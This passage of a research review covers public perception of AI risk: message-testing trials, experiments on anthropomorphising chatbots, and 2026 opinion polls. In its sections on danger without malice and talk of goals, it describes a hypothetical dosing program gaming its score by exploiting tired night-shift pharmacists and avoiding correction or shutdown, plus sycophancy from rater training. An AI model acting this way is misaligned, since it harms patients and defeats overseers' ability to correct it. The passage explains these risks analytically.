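The personal stories made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount. The average person who wrote one felt closer to the risk than about 64 percent of those who read the expert's story, where 50 percent would mean no effect. For policy attitudes, the figure was about 71 percent for satellite security but only 56 percent for science funding. The story about science funding had no clear effect on policy attitudes compared with unrelated writing.

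Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites because the subject divides people less. Between the trials, they had also replaced their two policy questions with seven more sensitive ones, which could explain some of the gap. The effect also seems to depend on how familiar people are with the subject. In the science funding trial, people who knew little about the subject changed their attitudes, while the rest hardly did. People new to the subject also changed their attitudes most at Harvard, so messages about AI may have less effect as the public hears more about it.

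Some trials exaggerate changes in policy support by asking people whether their views have changed, which encourages them to say yes. In a pilot experiment described in *Effective AI Outreach*, 80 percent of participants said that about three minutes of reading had made them more supportive of federal AI regulation. AI Impacts instead asked people for the same estimate twice, and most gave the same answer both times.

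None of the researchers in the AI trials surveyed participants again a week or a month later to see whether the change had lasted. Researchers have also barely tested whether the messages lead people to act. Hoes and Gilardi listed signing a petition among their outcomes, but in their article they analyse only the ratings of risks and benefits. People can hold an alarming belief without acting on it. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27 percent of 3,008 American voters polled in 2026 thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues.

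### Informing, alarming and soothing

A message informs people if it helps them judge a danger more accurately, which may leave them less worried. It alarms them if it raises their worry, or soothes them if it lowers their worry, regardless of the evidence. The trials can't distinguish informing from alarming, because they measure how much concern changed and nobody knows how much concern about advanced AI is warranted.

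In AI Impacts' polls, risk estimates rose when counterarguments were removed. A campaigner who only wanted to alarm people would therefore leave them out, while a company that only wanted to reassure its customers would include them without a reply. Someone who reads an argument, the main objection and the best reply is better informed than either audience, whichever way their estimate moves.

People who favour using vivid stories deliberately can argue that statistics aren't neutral either. Large numbers have little emotional effect, and months of harmless chatbot use make it hard to take a rare failure seriously, so a dry account may leave people less worried than the evidence warrants. A true story can also give people new information that is relevant to judging the risk. Most of Engagious' participants, for example, had not known about the Hugging Face break-in. Advocates of faster AI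 development also tell stories, about longer lives and endlessly patient tutors, and officials who use only statistics may lose the argument to them.

The main objection to vivid stories is that they work equally well for claims that are false or very unlikely. The most compelling story in the study by Ward and colleagues, about a victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, was also the only one set in a hypothetical future rather than taken from a news report. Ward and colleagues mention the television series *Chernobyl* as a case where vividness may have gone too far and harmed nuclear power. One victim's story also doesn't tell people how common the harm is, so it can further worry people who already worry too much. Audiences who later discover that a campaigner picked a story for its emotional effect may ignore the next warning, even if it is true.

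A gain of 0.06 points is hardly worth that risk. Describing a real incident is easier to defend and might have a larger effect, provided the speaker also explains how often such incidents happen and how much harm the one described did.

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend campaigning on jobs and children in the hope that the resulting rules, such as compulsory safety testing, would also reduce catastrophic risks. This is honest if campaigners believe what they say about jobs and children and tell people what else the rules are for. Trippenbach and colleagues do want campaigners to link everyday harms to wider regulation. But campaigners who hid their concern about extinction because messages about it do poorly in tests would be asking people to support laws without telling them one of the main reasons for those laws.

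The hospital with the dosing program could compare its staff's guesses with the audit to check whether a warning had informed the staff. Someone speaking about extinction has no such audit and can only check whether listeners can explain the main argument and the main objection to it.

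## Experiments on treating AI as if it had a mind

Many warnings about AI describe systems that want things, make plans or deceive people, and many companies give their chatbots names and a friendly manner. Both encourage people to anthropomorphise AI, which can lower or raise the risk they perceive. They may trust a system because it seems kind, or fear it because it seems to have a will of its own.

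### When people see a mind in a machine

In *On seeing human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) tried to explain why people anthropomorphise in some situations and not in others. One of the three parts of their theory is how readily knowledge about humans comes to mind and seems to apply. People know far more about being a person than about being anything else, so they fall back on that knowledge when they meet something unfamiliar. Eyes or a voice can be enough to trigger this response, according to Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*.

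Another part is effectance motivation, the wish to understand and predict the things one deals with. Calling a printer stubborn, for example, gives a person some idea of what it will do next. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, a paper about robots, explains that people anthropomorphise more when they are anxious about how a thing will behave or when predicting it matters to them. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) tested the idea in five studies and found that people anthropomorphised more when a thing was unpredictable or when they had more to gain from understanding it.

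The last part is the desire for company, so the theory predicts that lonely people will anthropomorphise more than others.

Chatbots fit all three parts. They write fluent sentences, even their developers can't fully predict what they will write, and they answer a lonely person at any hour. Removing a chatbot's name and face would make it a weaker reminder of a person, but it would still be unpredictable and always available.

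People can see a mind in something without liking it. *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind* (2014) points out that people seek closeness with friends but watch their enemies and try to anticipate them, and that both lead people to think about the other's mind. The theory can therefore explain both a user who treats a chatbot as a friend and one who suspects it of plotting, but it is less helpful for predicting which a given person will become.

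### Agency and experience

People also attribute different kinds of mind to different things. For *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), Gray, Gray and Wegner collected 2,399 online surveys about 13 characters, including a baby, a man, a frog, a dog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. In each survey, respondents compared all 78 pairs of characters on a single mental capacity or personal judgment. One question was whether a five-year-old girl is more or less able to feel pain than a chimpanzee.

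Gray and colleagues averaged the answers for each character and applied factor analysis, the technique Slovic used to map hazards. The 18 capacities formed two groups, experience and agency. Experience included 11 capacities, such as hunger, fear, pain, joy and consciousness. Agency included the other seven, such as self-control, planning, memory and thought. People saw God, for instance, as having a lot of agency but little experience.

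The two dimensions went with different moral judgments, as these correlations show.

| Judgment about a character | Agency | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| Would deserve punishment for causing a death | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Would be painful to harm | 0.26 | 0.85 |

People tend to hold a character responsible if they think it can plan and control itself, and they tend to want to protect it if they think it can feel.

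The analysis compared only 13 characters, and experience accounted for 88 percent of the variation and agency for 8 percent, so the split depends heavily on which characters the researchers chose. In *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) called the two-part conclusion premature. They argued that agency and experience may describe how people tell different beings apart rather than how people think about mental life, which the researchers divided into body, heart and mind. The two-part scheme is still useful for AI because many people think a chatbot reasons well and feels nothing.

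### Taking advice from ChatGPT

We might expect people to trust a chatbot more if they think it is conscious. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) describes earlier work that points this way. For example, studies found that people trusted a self-driving car more if it had a name, a gender and a voice, although none of these affects how well a car drives. But a voice may make a car seem more intelligent, more capable of feeling, or both, so these studies can't show which impression produced the trust.

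Colombatto and colleagues therefore measured the impressions separately. In July and August 2024, they asked 410 Americans 40 quiz questions, such as whether Colombia or Germany has the larger population. After each answer, participants saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, which let the researchers control its accuracy. It was right 62 percent of the time, about as often as the participants' own first answers.

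Participants also rated ChatGPT's consciousness from 1 (clearly not conscious) to 100 (clearly conscious). Fifty-seven percent allowed some possibility of consciousness by choosing a number above 1. Their ratings averaged about 37, but the median across the whole sample was 6. Ratings averaged 59 out of 100 for ten capacities related to intelligence, such as planning and memory, and 12 for ten capacities related to experience, such as fear and happiness.

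When the advice contradicted their first answer, people switched 58 percent of the time. Those who thought ChatGPT more intelligent switched more often, and those who attributed more capacity for experience to it switched slightly less. Ratings of ChatGPT's consciousness had a correlation of −0.10 with taking its advice. This correlation is too weak to show that people who think ChatGPT is more conscious follow its advice less, but the analysis gave strong evidence that they do not follow it more.

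Self-reported trust showed a different pattern from the quiz. Participants who gave higher consciousness ratings also said they trusted ChatGPT's advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25). Without the quiz, a survey would have suggested that people who believe in machine consciousness rely more on machines.

All of these results are correlational, because nobody assigned the participants their beliefs. People who find ChatGPT intelligent may take its advice because they have had good experiences with it. Users of companion apps such as Replika attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT and took less of its advice, perhaps because they differ from other people in ways the study didn't measure. Colombatto and colleagues note that feelings may matter more when someone asks for relationship advice than when they ask for the population of Colombia.

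Following the advice barely improved participants' accuracy. They answered correctly 62.7 percent of the time before seeing it and 63.1 percent after. People who happened to receive more accurate advice were no more likely to accept it, so participants seem to have relied on their general impression of ChatGPT, since they had little else to judge the advice by in such a short quiz.

### Making a chatbot more human

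*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned people to different versions of a chatbot to test whether a humanlike design causes trust. The experiment was the second of two studies, which together involved 3,500 people in ten countries.

In their first study, 1,100 people chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o model for about four minutes in their own language, on everyday topics such as food. Afterwards, 68 percent rated it as somewhat or completely humanlike, and 75 percent placed it at the "conscious" end of a five-point scale. This is hard to reconcile with the median of 6 out of 100 in the American quiz study. The countries differed, and the participants had just had a pleasant conversation. Some may also have understood "conscious" as something like "attentive".

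Participants' open-ended answers support this reading. When Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked what had made the chatbot seem human or not, 32 percent mentioned the flow of the conversation and 23 percent its response speed, while fewer than 0.5 percent mentioned consciousness. These percentages are rough because an AI model sorted the answers and often disagreed with the human coders, who also often disagreed with each other. But the gap is large enough to suggest that few people think about machine consciousness until they are asked about it.

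The experiment involved another 2,400 people, 400 each from the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. The researchers varied two things about the chatbot:

- **Design.** The humanlike version had a human emoji and a local first name, wrote informally, and varied the speed and length of its replies. The machine-like version had a robot emoji and gave quick, neutral, uniform replies.
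- **Sociability.** The sociable version was warm and empathetic, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. The other version kept to facts and the task.

Combining these gave four chatbots, each used by about 600 people. All four ran on the same model, and all participants knew they were talking to an AI.

To measure trust through behaviour, the researchers had participants play a game for real money. Each person started with 100 points and could send any number of them, x, to the chatbot. The researchers tripled whatever the person sent, and the chatbot then decided how many points, y, to return. The person finished with

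(100 − x) + y

points. Someone who sent 50 points gave the chatbot 150 to divide. If it returned 75, the person ended up with 125, and if it returned nothing, with 50. The number of points sent was the measure of trust.

People rated the most humanlike chatbot 0.39 higher on a five-point scale of humanlikeness than the most machine-like one. They did not see it as more intelligent, competent or conscious, and they sent it almost exactly the same number of points. The sample was large enough to rule out an average difference of more than a fifth of a standard deviation. The humanlike version made people write more messages, but it also wrote more itself, which may have made the conversations longer.

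Those effects are causal and averaged across the six countries. The researchers put more emphasis on the differences between countries. Brazilians who used a humanlike version reported more trust in it and were keener to use it again. Japanese participants reported less trust in a chatbot that had the humanlike design but not the sociable manner. Each version had about 100 users per country, and the study allowed 108 comparisons with the machine-like chatbot (three for each of six outcomes in six countries). If humanlike design had no effect anywhere, about five of the 108 would still pass the usual test of significance. The evidence for the average effects is therefore much stronger than the evidence that culture determines whether humanlike design builds trust.

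The game also measures an unusual kind of trust, because the researchers told participants that the AI was trying to maximise its own points. Sending it money was therefore a bet on its generosity. A chatbot's friendliness might have more effect on whether someone believes its medical advice or tells it a secret. All four researchers worked at Google, which sells chatbots, when they did the study, and they conclude that designers have room to add humanlike features in low-risk settings. The data support this conclusion for a four-minute chat about food, but they don't show whether it holds for a companion that someone talks to every night for a year.

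### Trust and the risk of following advice

In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) had 1,256 people, mostly Americans, ask a simulated financial adviser how to invest their savings. The adviser had a man's photograph or a picture of a computer, was called "David" or "bot#156", and wrote in a friendly or a machine-like style. Participants then rated how humanlike it was, how much they trusted it, and how risky it would be to follow its recommendation.

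The friendly writing style did the most to make the adviser seem human. The photograph had a smaller effect, and the name had none. On a seven-point scale of humanlikeness, the fully humanlike version scored 0.57 points higher than the fully machine-like one. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so these effects are causal. But the version people saw made no clear difference to their trust.

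The paper's main findings instead compare people who found the adviser more or less humanlike, whichever version they saw. Reani and colleagues distinguish cognitive trust, which is confidence in an adviser's competence, from affective trust, which is a feeling of warmth and goodwill. For each extra point of perceived humanlikeness, cognitive trust was 0.218 points higher. For each extra point of cognitive trust, perceived risk was 0.320 points lower. Multiplying these gives the link that runs through trust:

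0.218 × (−0.320) ≈ −0.070

Among people with equal cognitive trust, however, each extra point of humanlikeness went with 0.154 points more perceived risk. Adding the two gives the overall relation:

0.154 − 0.070 = 0.084

People who found the adviser more human trusted its competence more, and that trust was associated with seeing less risk. Overall, though, they saw slightly more risk. Reani and colleagues suggest that an almost-human manner may cause unease, or that friendliness may seem like salesmanship. The direct link between seeming human and perceived risk was stronger among people who said they knew a lot about finance.

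Only the indirect link between humanlikeness and risk, through trust, held up well. The direct link disappeared when the researchers analysed all the relations together in a different statistical model. Both links are also correlational. Someone who is generally enthusiastic about AI may rate an adviser as humanlike, competent and safe without any of these opinions causing the others.

The study was probably too small for its random assignment to show whether humanlikeness causes trust. If humanlikeness raises trust as much as the correlations suggest, the most humanlike version should have raised cognitive trust by only about 0.12 points (0.57 × 0.218). With about 157 people per version, the researchers would probably have missed a difference that small.

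### What makes an AI seem threatening

Stories about AI usually give it both feelings and a will of its own, so it is hard to tell which one alarms people. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, separated the two in four experiments with 2,702 Americans. Participants read about Corion, an imaginary office assistant. In some versions Corion was autonomous. It could turn itself on, and it dropped its calculations to read about the wind. In other versions Corion was sentient and felt intense pleasure when a cool breeze came in. Participants then rated how harmful AI in general might be and how much they supported banning advanced AI.

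| Experiment | People | Effect of autonomy on perceived harm | Effect of sentience on perceived harm | Effect of sentience on support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Increase | Not tested | Not tested |
| 2 | 256 | Not tested | Increase | Increase |
| 3 | 741 | Increase | None | Decrease |
| 4 | 1,451 | Increase | None | None |

Describing AI as autonomous made it seem more harmful in every experiment that tested this, but describing it as sentient did so only in Experiment 2. That was the only experiment that described Corion's feelings without mentioning its autonomy, and readers of the sentient version also rated it as far more autonomous (by about 37 points out of 100). They may have seen it as more harmful because they assumed it was autonomous. When the text specified both whether the AI was autonomous and whether it had feelings, adding feelings did not make it seem more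 harmful.

These effects are causal, but small. In the largest experiment, autonomy accounted for about 0.3 percent of the variation in perceived harm, and it never changed support for bans. The autonomous Corion also abandoned its assigned work, so readers may have been responding to disobedience, a reasonable concern with an office assistant, rather than to independence.

Sentience had a larger effect on whether people saw a mind in Corion, and both qualities tended to make people more willing to treat AI systems as deserving respect and fairness. This roughly matches the earlier finding by Gray and colleagues that the more people thought something could feel, the more they wanted to protect it, and the more they thought it could plan, the more they held it responsible.

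### Danger without malice

Anthropomorphism can lead people to trust a system just because it seems friendly, or to look for danger only in systems that seem hostile.

Friendliness is much weaker evidence of goodwill in a chatbot than in a person. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues made a cold chatbot warm by changing its instructions, without changing the underlying model. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Technological folie à deux* that training can also make a chatbot more pleasant at the expense of accuracy. During training, people rate a chatbot's answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more of what the raters like. Raters tend to like answers that agree with them, so the model can become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their mistakes. Dohnány and colleagues cite an experiment in which training a chatbot to be more empathetic also made it more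 likely to promote conspiracy theories and confirm false beliefs.

They call the general problem proxy failure. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what people actually want, such as a citation count for a scholar's contribution. Suppose raters score each answer by adding points for usefulness and flattery. A frank answer with 8 for usefulness and 1 for flattery gets 9, while a flattering answer with 5 for each gets 10. Training on these scores favours the flattering answer, though it is less useful and nobody intended to deceive anyone.

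How much harm anthropomorphism itself causes is uncertain. Dohnány and colleagues describe patients whose delusions seemed to grow through long conversations with chatbots, and studies in which the heaviest users were lonelier and more emotionally dependent. But loneliness may also lead people to use chatbots more, and the researchers acknowledge there is little direct evidence that seeing a chatbot as human makes people easier to mislead. They cite the population quiz, in which perceived intelligence mattered more than perceived consciousness.

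The opposite error is to picture a dangerous AI as a villain. Pauketat and colleagues note that AIs were villains in fiction before they existed, and that the word "robot" comes from a play in which robots rebel against humanity. A system can do serious harm without any hostility, but someone who expects a dangerous AI to act like a villain may be reassured by a system that shows no anger or ambition. None of these experiments tested whether people reason this way.

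Suppose a hospital trains its dosing program to reduce how often pharmacists overrule it, on the theory that they rarely overrule a good dose. The program can improve its score by recommending better doses, but also by recommending whatever a tired pharmacist is likely to approve, or by holding back unusual doses until the night shift, when few people check them. Training will reinforce any of these that work. The program could therefore harm patients without disliking them, because the score doesn't include their health.

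Making such a program more competent could make it more dangerous, since it would get better at finding gaps in the pharmacists' attention. If it could also plan ahead, it might avoid being corrected or switched off, because either would lower its future score. This argument assumes that the program pursues its score consistently over a long period, which a simple dosing tool would not do. Human malice also still matters, because people can use a perfectly obedient system to hurt others.

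### When talk of goals is useful

It is sometimes reasonable to describe an AI system as wanting something. Few people can predict a strong chess program's next move by reading its code, but anyone who knows the rules can assume that it wants to win and predict that it will take an undefended queen. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance, and it works for chess programs whether or not they have any feelings about winning.

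The same approach can help with the dosing program. A manager will probably think of the night shift after asking what a clever employee would do if their only target were to avoid being overruled, but may miss it if they insist that the program is only arithmetic.

Describing a system by its goals becomes misleading when people assume it also has the rest of human nature. A human employee who wanted fewer corrections would usually also care about the patients, fear being caught and feel ashamed of killing someone. The program's score is no reason to expect any of this from the program. It is therefore safest to infer a system's goals from how developers trained it and what it has done, and riskiest to infer them from its tone of voice. Even a well-supported description may fail in unfamiliar situations, because developers can't be sure what a system has learned from its training.

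### Whether AI has experiences

Predicting a system's behavior from its goals doesn't show whether it feels anything. Researchers disagree about what consciousness is and how anyone could detect it in a machine. Some companies have begun to study the welfare of their models, but Microsoft's head of AI has called such research premature and dangerous.

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, compared the views of 582 AI researchers with those of 825 American adults in May 2024. They defined subjective experience as having one's own viewpoint, from which one sees or hears things and feels, for example, pleasure or pain.

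| | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance that AI has experiences now (2024) | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Median chance that AI never will | 10% | 25% |
| Agree that AI with experiences would be more dangerous to humanity | 46% | 59% |
| Agree that developers should never build it | 17% | 41% |

The two groups made similar forecasts, but the public was more inclined than the AI researchers to think that AI will never have experiences, and more worried about what would follow if it did. Only 6 percent of the researchers who received the invitation took part, so they may not represent their field. They were experts on AI rather than consciousness, and both groups were judging the systems of early 2024.

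The public's view is that AI with experiences would be more dangerous, but in the Corion experiments, feelings added nothing to perceived harm once readers knew how autonomous the system was. People who answered Dreksler's question may have imagined a system that could also act on its feelings. Their belief is still defensible, because people may hesitate to switch off a system they think can suffer, and a system that really could suffer might have its own reasons to resist.

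The groups also disagreed about which abilities require an AI to have experiences. Most of the public thought an AI would need them to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write a complex book. Most researchers did not think any of the abilities in the survey required them. A voter who shares the public's view and is sure that machines feel nothing will expect them never to do such work competently, and so may underestimate both how useful and how harmful they could be.

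## Opinion polls on what people fear from AI

About half of American adults say AI worries them more than it excites them, but fewer than one in a hundred name it as the country's most important problem. Pollsters measure concern by asking people how they feel about AI, and salience by asking them to weigh it against prices, healthcare and wars.

### Rising worry among the young

Since 2021, the polling organisation Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In late June 2026, 52 percent of 3,488 adults were more concerned, 37 percent felt both equally and 9 percent were more excited, according to *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026). The table shows the percentage who were more concerned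 than excited.

| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31 | 42 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 59 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 61 | 59 |
| All adults | 37 | 52 | 52 |

The national level of concern was the same in 2026 as in 2023, but concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64. Figures for one age group are less precise than the national figure, but the 24-point rise among adults under 30 since 2021 is far too large to be chance.

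Worry about jobs may be part of the reason for the wider unease. McClain and Park found that the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61 percent in 2024 to 73 percent in 2026. Among people over 65, it rose from 58 to 63 percent. These increases are consistent with the trend in wider unease, but they don't show that worry about jobs caused it.

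British adults are also more negative than positive about AI. *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (King's College London, 2026) reports an April 2026 Opinium survey of 2,000 people, in which 41 percent were afraid of AI and 48 percent would rather avoid it. When asked whether AI was positive for humanity, 24 percent agreed and 39 percent disagreed. Between a quarter and a third of people neither agreed nor disagreed with questions like these, so many may not have a firm opinion.

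### AI among America's top ten fears

Chapman University in California has surveyed Americans' fears since 2014. In April 2026 it asked 1,221 adults how afraid they were of each item on a long list. AI harming the political process came third, with 51.9 percent "afraid" or "very afraid", and AI hurting the economy came seventh, with 49.7 percent. Corrupt government officials came first, at 61.1 percent, and a new world war second, at 58 percent, according to the Greek news site Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*.

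The exact ranks mean little. As Popular Science pointed out, the margin of error was 3.79 percentage points, so anything from third to tenth place is a toss-up. For a simple random sample of n people and an answer near 50 percent, the margin is about

98 ÷ √n

percentage points, or 2.8 points for 1,221 people. Real margins are usually larger because pollsters count some people's answers more heavily than others' to make the sample match the population. Chapman's margin of 3.79 points is what a simple random sample of about 670 people would give.

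AI entered the top ten fears in Chapman University's survey for the first time in 2026, probably at least partly because Chapman asked new questions, so its appearance there doesn't show that fear of AI has grown. The 2025 list has no matching entries for AI harming politics or the economy. Popular Science reported that 2026 was the first year Chapman asked about AI, but *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) already included AI replacing people in the workforce, which 49.2 percent feared. Almost the same share feared AI hurting the economy a year later.

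People seem to worry about more than losing work. In 2026, the fears of AI replacing workers and of AI harming personal relationships both ranked in the top 25, below both top-ten items, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most*.

### Why the percentages disagree

In spring and early summer 2026, three American polls asked how people felt about AI and got very different figures for concern.

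| Poll | What people were asked to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, March | Rate their concern and their excitement separately | 80% at least somewhat concerned, 35% excited |
| YouGov, March–April | Select every word that described their feelings | 54% cautious, 47% concerned, 38% sceptical |
| Pew Research Center, June | Choose concern, excitement or both equally | 52% more concerned than excited |

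Opinion can't have changed enough in three months to explain this. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found more concern than excitement, but people could express both. The two figures, as given in Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026), add up to 115 percent, so at least 15 percent of people were both concerned and excited. On Pew's question, many of them would probably have chosen "equally". Quinnipiac's 80 percent also includes people who were only "somewhat" concerned. YouGov's poll (2026) gave people a list of words, so those who were mildly worried may have ticked "cautious" and left "concerned" blank.

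A newspaper could therefore honestly report that 47, 52 or 80 percent of Americans are concerned about AI. The 80 percent figure is a fair estimate of how many have some worry, but it would overstate how many are alarmed.

The wording of a poll question can also make a claim more persuasive. King's College London found that 56 percent of the British public agreed with a prediction by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Only 25 percent agreed with a World Economic Forum forecast that AI would create twice as many jobs as it displaced by 2030. People may be pessimistic about jobs, but they may also more readily believe a warning from someone who sells the product. Pollsters could distinguish between these explanations by attributing the same forecast to different sources.

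How pollsters find people can also affect the results. Gallup telephones randomly chosen numbers, whereas Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* surveyed 5,154 people from online panels, with quotas for age, gender, race and region. Quotas make a sample resemble the country on those traits, but neither quotas nor a larger sample ensures that people who sign up for online surveys feel the same way about technology as everyone else.

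### How AI ranks against other problems

How people compare AI with other issues depends heavily on whether the poll gives them a list of issues. The table shows four questions that Americans answered in 2026.

| Question | Date | AI | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the country's most important problem? (Gallup, no list) | July | Below 0.5% | Government and poor leadership, 28% |
| Should this be a high priority for Congress? (AP-NORC) | October | About 40% | Lower living costs, about 80% |
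| Is this very important to your vote? (Pew Research Center) | October | 44% | The economy, 84% |
| Are you very concerned about this? (Pew Research Center) | September–October | 50% | Petrol and energy prices, 74% |

Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 adults to name the most important problem in their own words and allowed more than one answer. The share who gave an answer in the category closest to AI, "advancement of computers/technology", rounded to zero. Only 1 percent gave an answer about unemployment or jobs, which may include people who feared losing their jobs to AI.

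A list reminds people of issues they would not have thought of, and they can agree that an issue matters without giving anything up. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), the average voter called about eight of the 16 issues very important (the percentages add up to 823). AI came eleventh, just below gun policy. Among Democratic voters, 54 percent called AI very important, compared with 34 percent of Republican voters.

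The AP-NORC poll surveyed 1,119 adults in mid-October, according to Fakti.bg's *Americans want Congress to cut spending and end war*, and asked about new laws rather than AI itself. National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war* reported that about as many voters wanted Congress to prioritise regulating AI as wanted it to investigate the Trump administration. Saad's (2026) *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* also found that voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war.

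AI ranks higher when polls ask how concerned people are. In Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public's Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026), half of 5,062 adults were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, compared with 73 percent for the price of food and 48 percent for people being unable to find jobs. Fewer than half as many were very concerned about the stock market as about AI.

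These polls don't show that AI has climbed the rankings since autumn 2026. The difference between Gallup's figure in July and Pew's 44 percent in October isn't evidence of a surge, because Pew gave respondents a list and Gallup didn't. Gallup is the better guide to change because it repeats its question every month, and AI's category never rose above 1 percent between January and July. Showing a rise would require answers to the same question from before and after the autumn.

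A person can be very worried about AI and still rank it below more immediate problems, such as paying the rent, so low salience doesn't mean the worry is insincere. But a politician who reads only the polls on concern will overestimate how many votes AI is likely to change.

### Women and men

In Britain, women are more negative about AI than men. King's College London found that 18 percent of women and 30 percent of men considered it positive for humanity. Among students, who were more favourable than the public, the figures were 39 percent for women and 52 percent for men.

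A study in *PNAS Nexus* attributes the difference between women and men partly to women being less willing, on average, to take risks, and partly to their having more to lose from AI at work. Most of the British students have not started their careers, so differences between the jobs men and women currently hold can't fully explain why male and female students disagree. They may still expect different careers, though, and a greater dislike of risk among women could also affect the students' views.

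### People who use AI and people who don't

In the Chapman survey, 46 percent of people who used AI at least weekly feared that it would harm politics, compared with 55 percent of people who never used it. Using AI may make people less afraid of it, but the difference could also arise if use had no effect.

Suppose that 40 percent of technology enthusiasts and 60 percent of everyone else have this fear, whether or not they use AI. If enthusiasts make up 70 percent of weekly users and 25 percent of people who never use AI, the shares who are afraid will be

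- 0.70 × 40 + 0.30 × 60 = 46 percent of weekly users
- 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 60 = 55 percent of people who never use it.

Fear may also keep people away from AI, in which case causation would run in the opposite direction from the one people usually assume. Part of the gap could also be chance. If each group contained a third of Chapman's sample, the margin of error on the gap would be about nine points, as large as the gap itself.

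Other polls give little reason to expect wider use of AI to calm people. Quinnipiac found that the share of Americans using AI to research topics rose from 37 to 51 percent in a year, while the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 percent. Using AI could still have reassured individuals while news about it alarmed users and non-users alike.

The people who like AI most are not always the least worried about its effects. British students use AI more often than workers do and are more likely than the public to call it good for humanity (43 versus 24 percent). But they are also more likely to believe that it will destroy jobs fast enough to cause civil unrest (34 versus 22 percent).

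Even if using AI did reduce fear, the calmer users might not be better judges of the danger. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the Rutgers researchers, said that use seems to raise people's confidence much faster than their knowledge. Researchers could test how use affects fear by giving an AI system to randomly chosen people who don't have one and comparing their fears with a control group's several months later.

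### Which jobs people fear giving to AI

Fear also depends on what the AI would be doing. Dong and colleagues asked 10,000 people in 20 countries about AI in six jobs, including doctor, judge and care worker. They also asked which human qualities, such as warmth or fairness, each job needs and how far AI could have them. People tended to be more afraid when they thought the job needed qualities that AI lacked.

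This helps explain why someone might welcome an AI that reads X-rays but fear one that sentences criminals. It could also explain differences between countries, since people in one country may expect a judge to be compassionate while people in another mainly want consistency. However, people may rate AI as unfair because they already dislike it. The theory also explains little about the most common AI fear in the Chapman survey, because an AI could harm politics without taking anyone's job.

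In the experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, people did not trust a chatbot with more money when it was warmer and more humanlike, so a company may not gain trust by making its AI seem warmer. An AI can also seem fair without being fair.

### One's own job and everyone else's

People are much less worried about their own jobs than about jobs in general. In Britain, 69 percent of workers worried about the economic impact of job losses from AI, but only 38 percent worried that it would replace them. In the American Quinnipiac poll, 70 percent of adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities, while 30 percent of workers worried that it would make their own job obsolete.

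Some of this may be wishful thinking, but most people could be right on both counts. If AI eliminated one job in ten, the economy could suffer badly while nine workers in ten kept their jobs. Many people see AI as a threat to somebody else, which may help explain why it ranks low as a political issue, though none of these polls tested that explanation.

### What people do about their fears

Polls record what people say they do or plan to do, but not whether they do it. King's College London found that 48 percent of the British public would rather avoid AI, but 43 percent expected to use it and 26 percent expected not to. Some of those who expected to use it may have little choice, because their employer or bank has adopted it.

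People who have seen AI make mistakes don't always check what it tells them. Well over 80 percent of British students who use AI had run into problems with its answers, most often factual mistakes, but only 43 percent said they usually or always checked its output. The true figure may be lower, since students know they are supposed to check.

Predicting votes from these polls is also hard. In Pew's October survey, 61 percent of registered voters said they disliked political leaders who supported building data centres nearby, and 8 percent liked them. Among Republican voters, 44 percent disliked such leaders and 42 percent had no feelings either way. These figures suggest people can feel more strongly about a local building project than about AI as a national issue. But voters who dislike a candidate's position on data centres may still vote for the candidate, especially if they agree with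 them about the economy.

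## How publics and governments reacted to real alarms

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident killed nobody, and scientists expected few if any cancers from the radiation. But Slovic wrote in 1987 that no other accident in American history had cost society so much. It crippled the company that owned the plant, brought stricter rules for the whole industry and turned more people against nuclear power.

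### How alarm spreads

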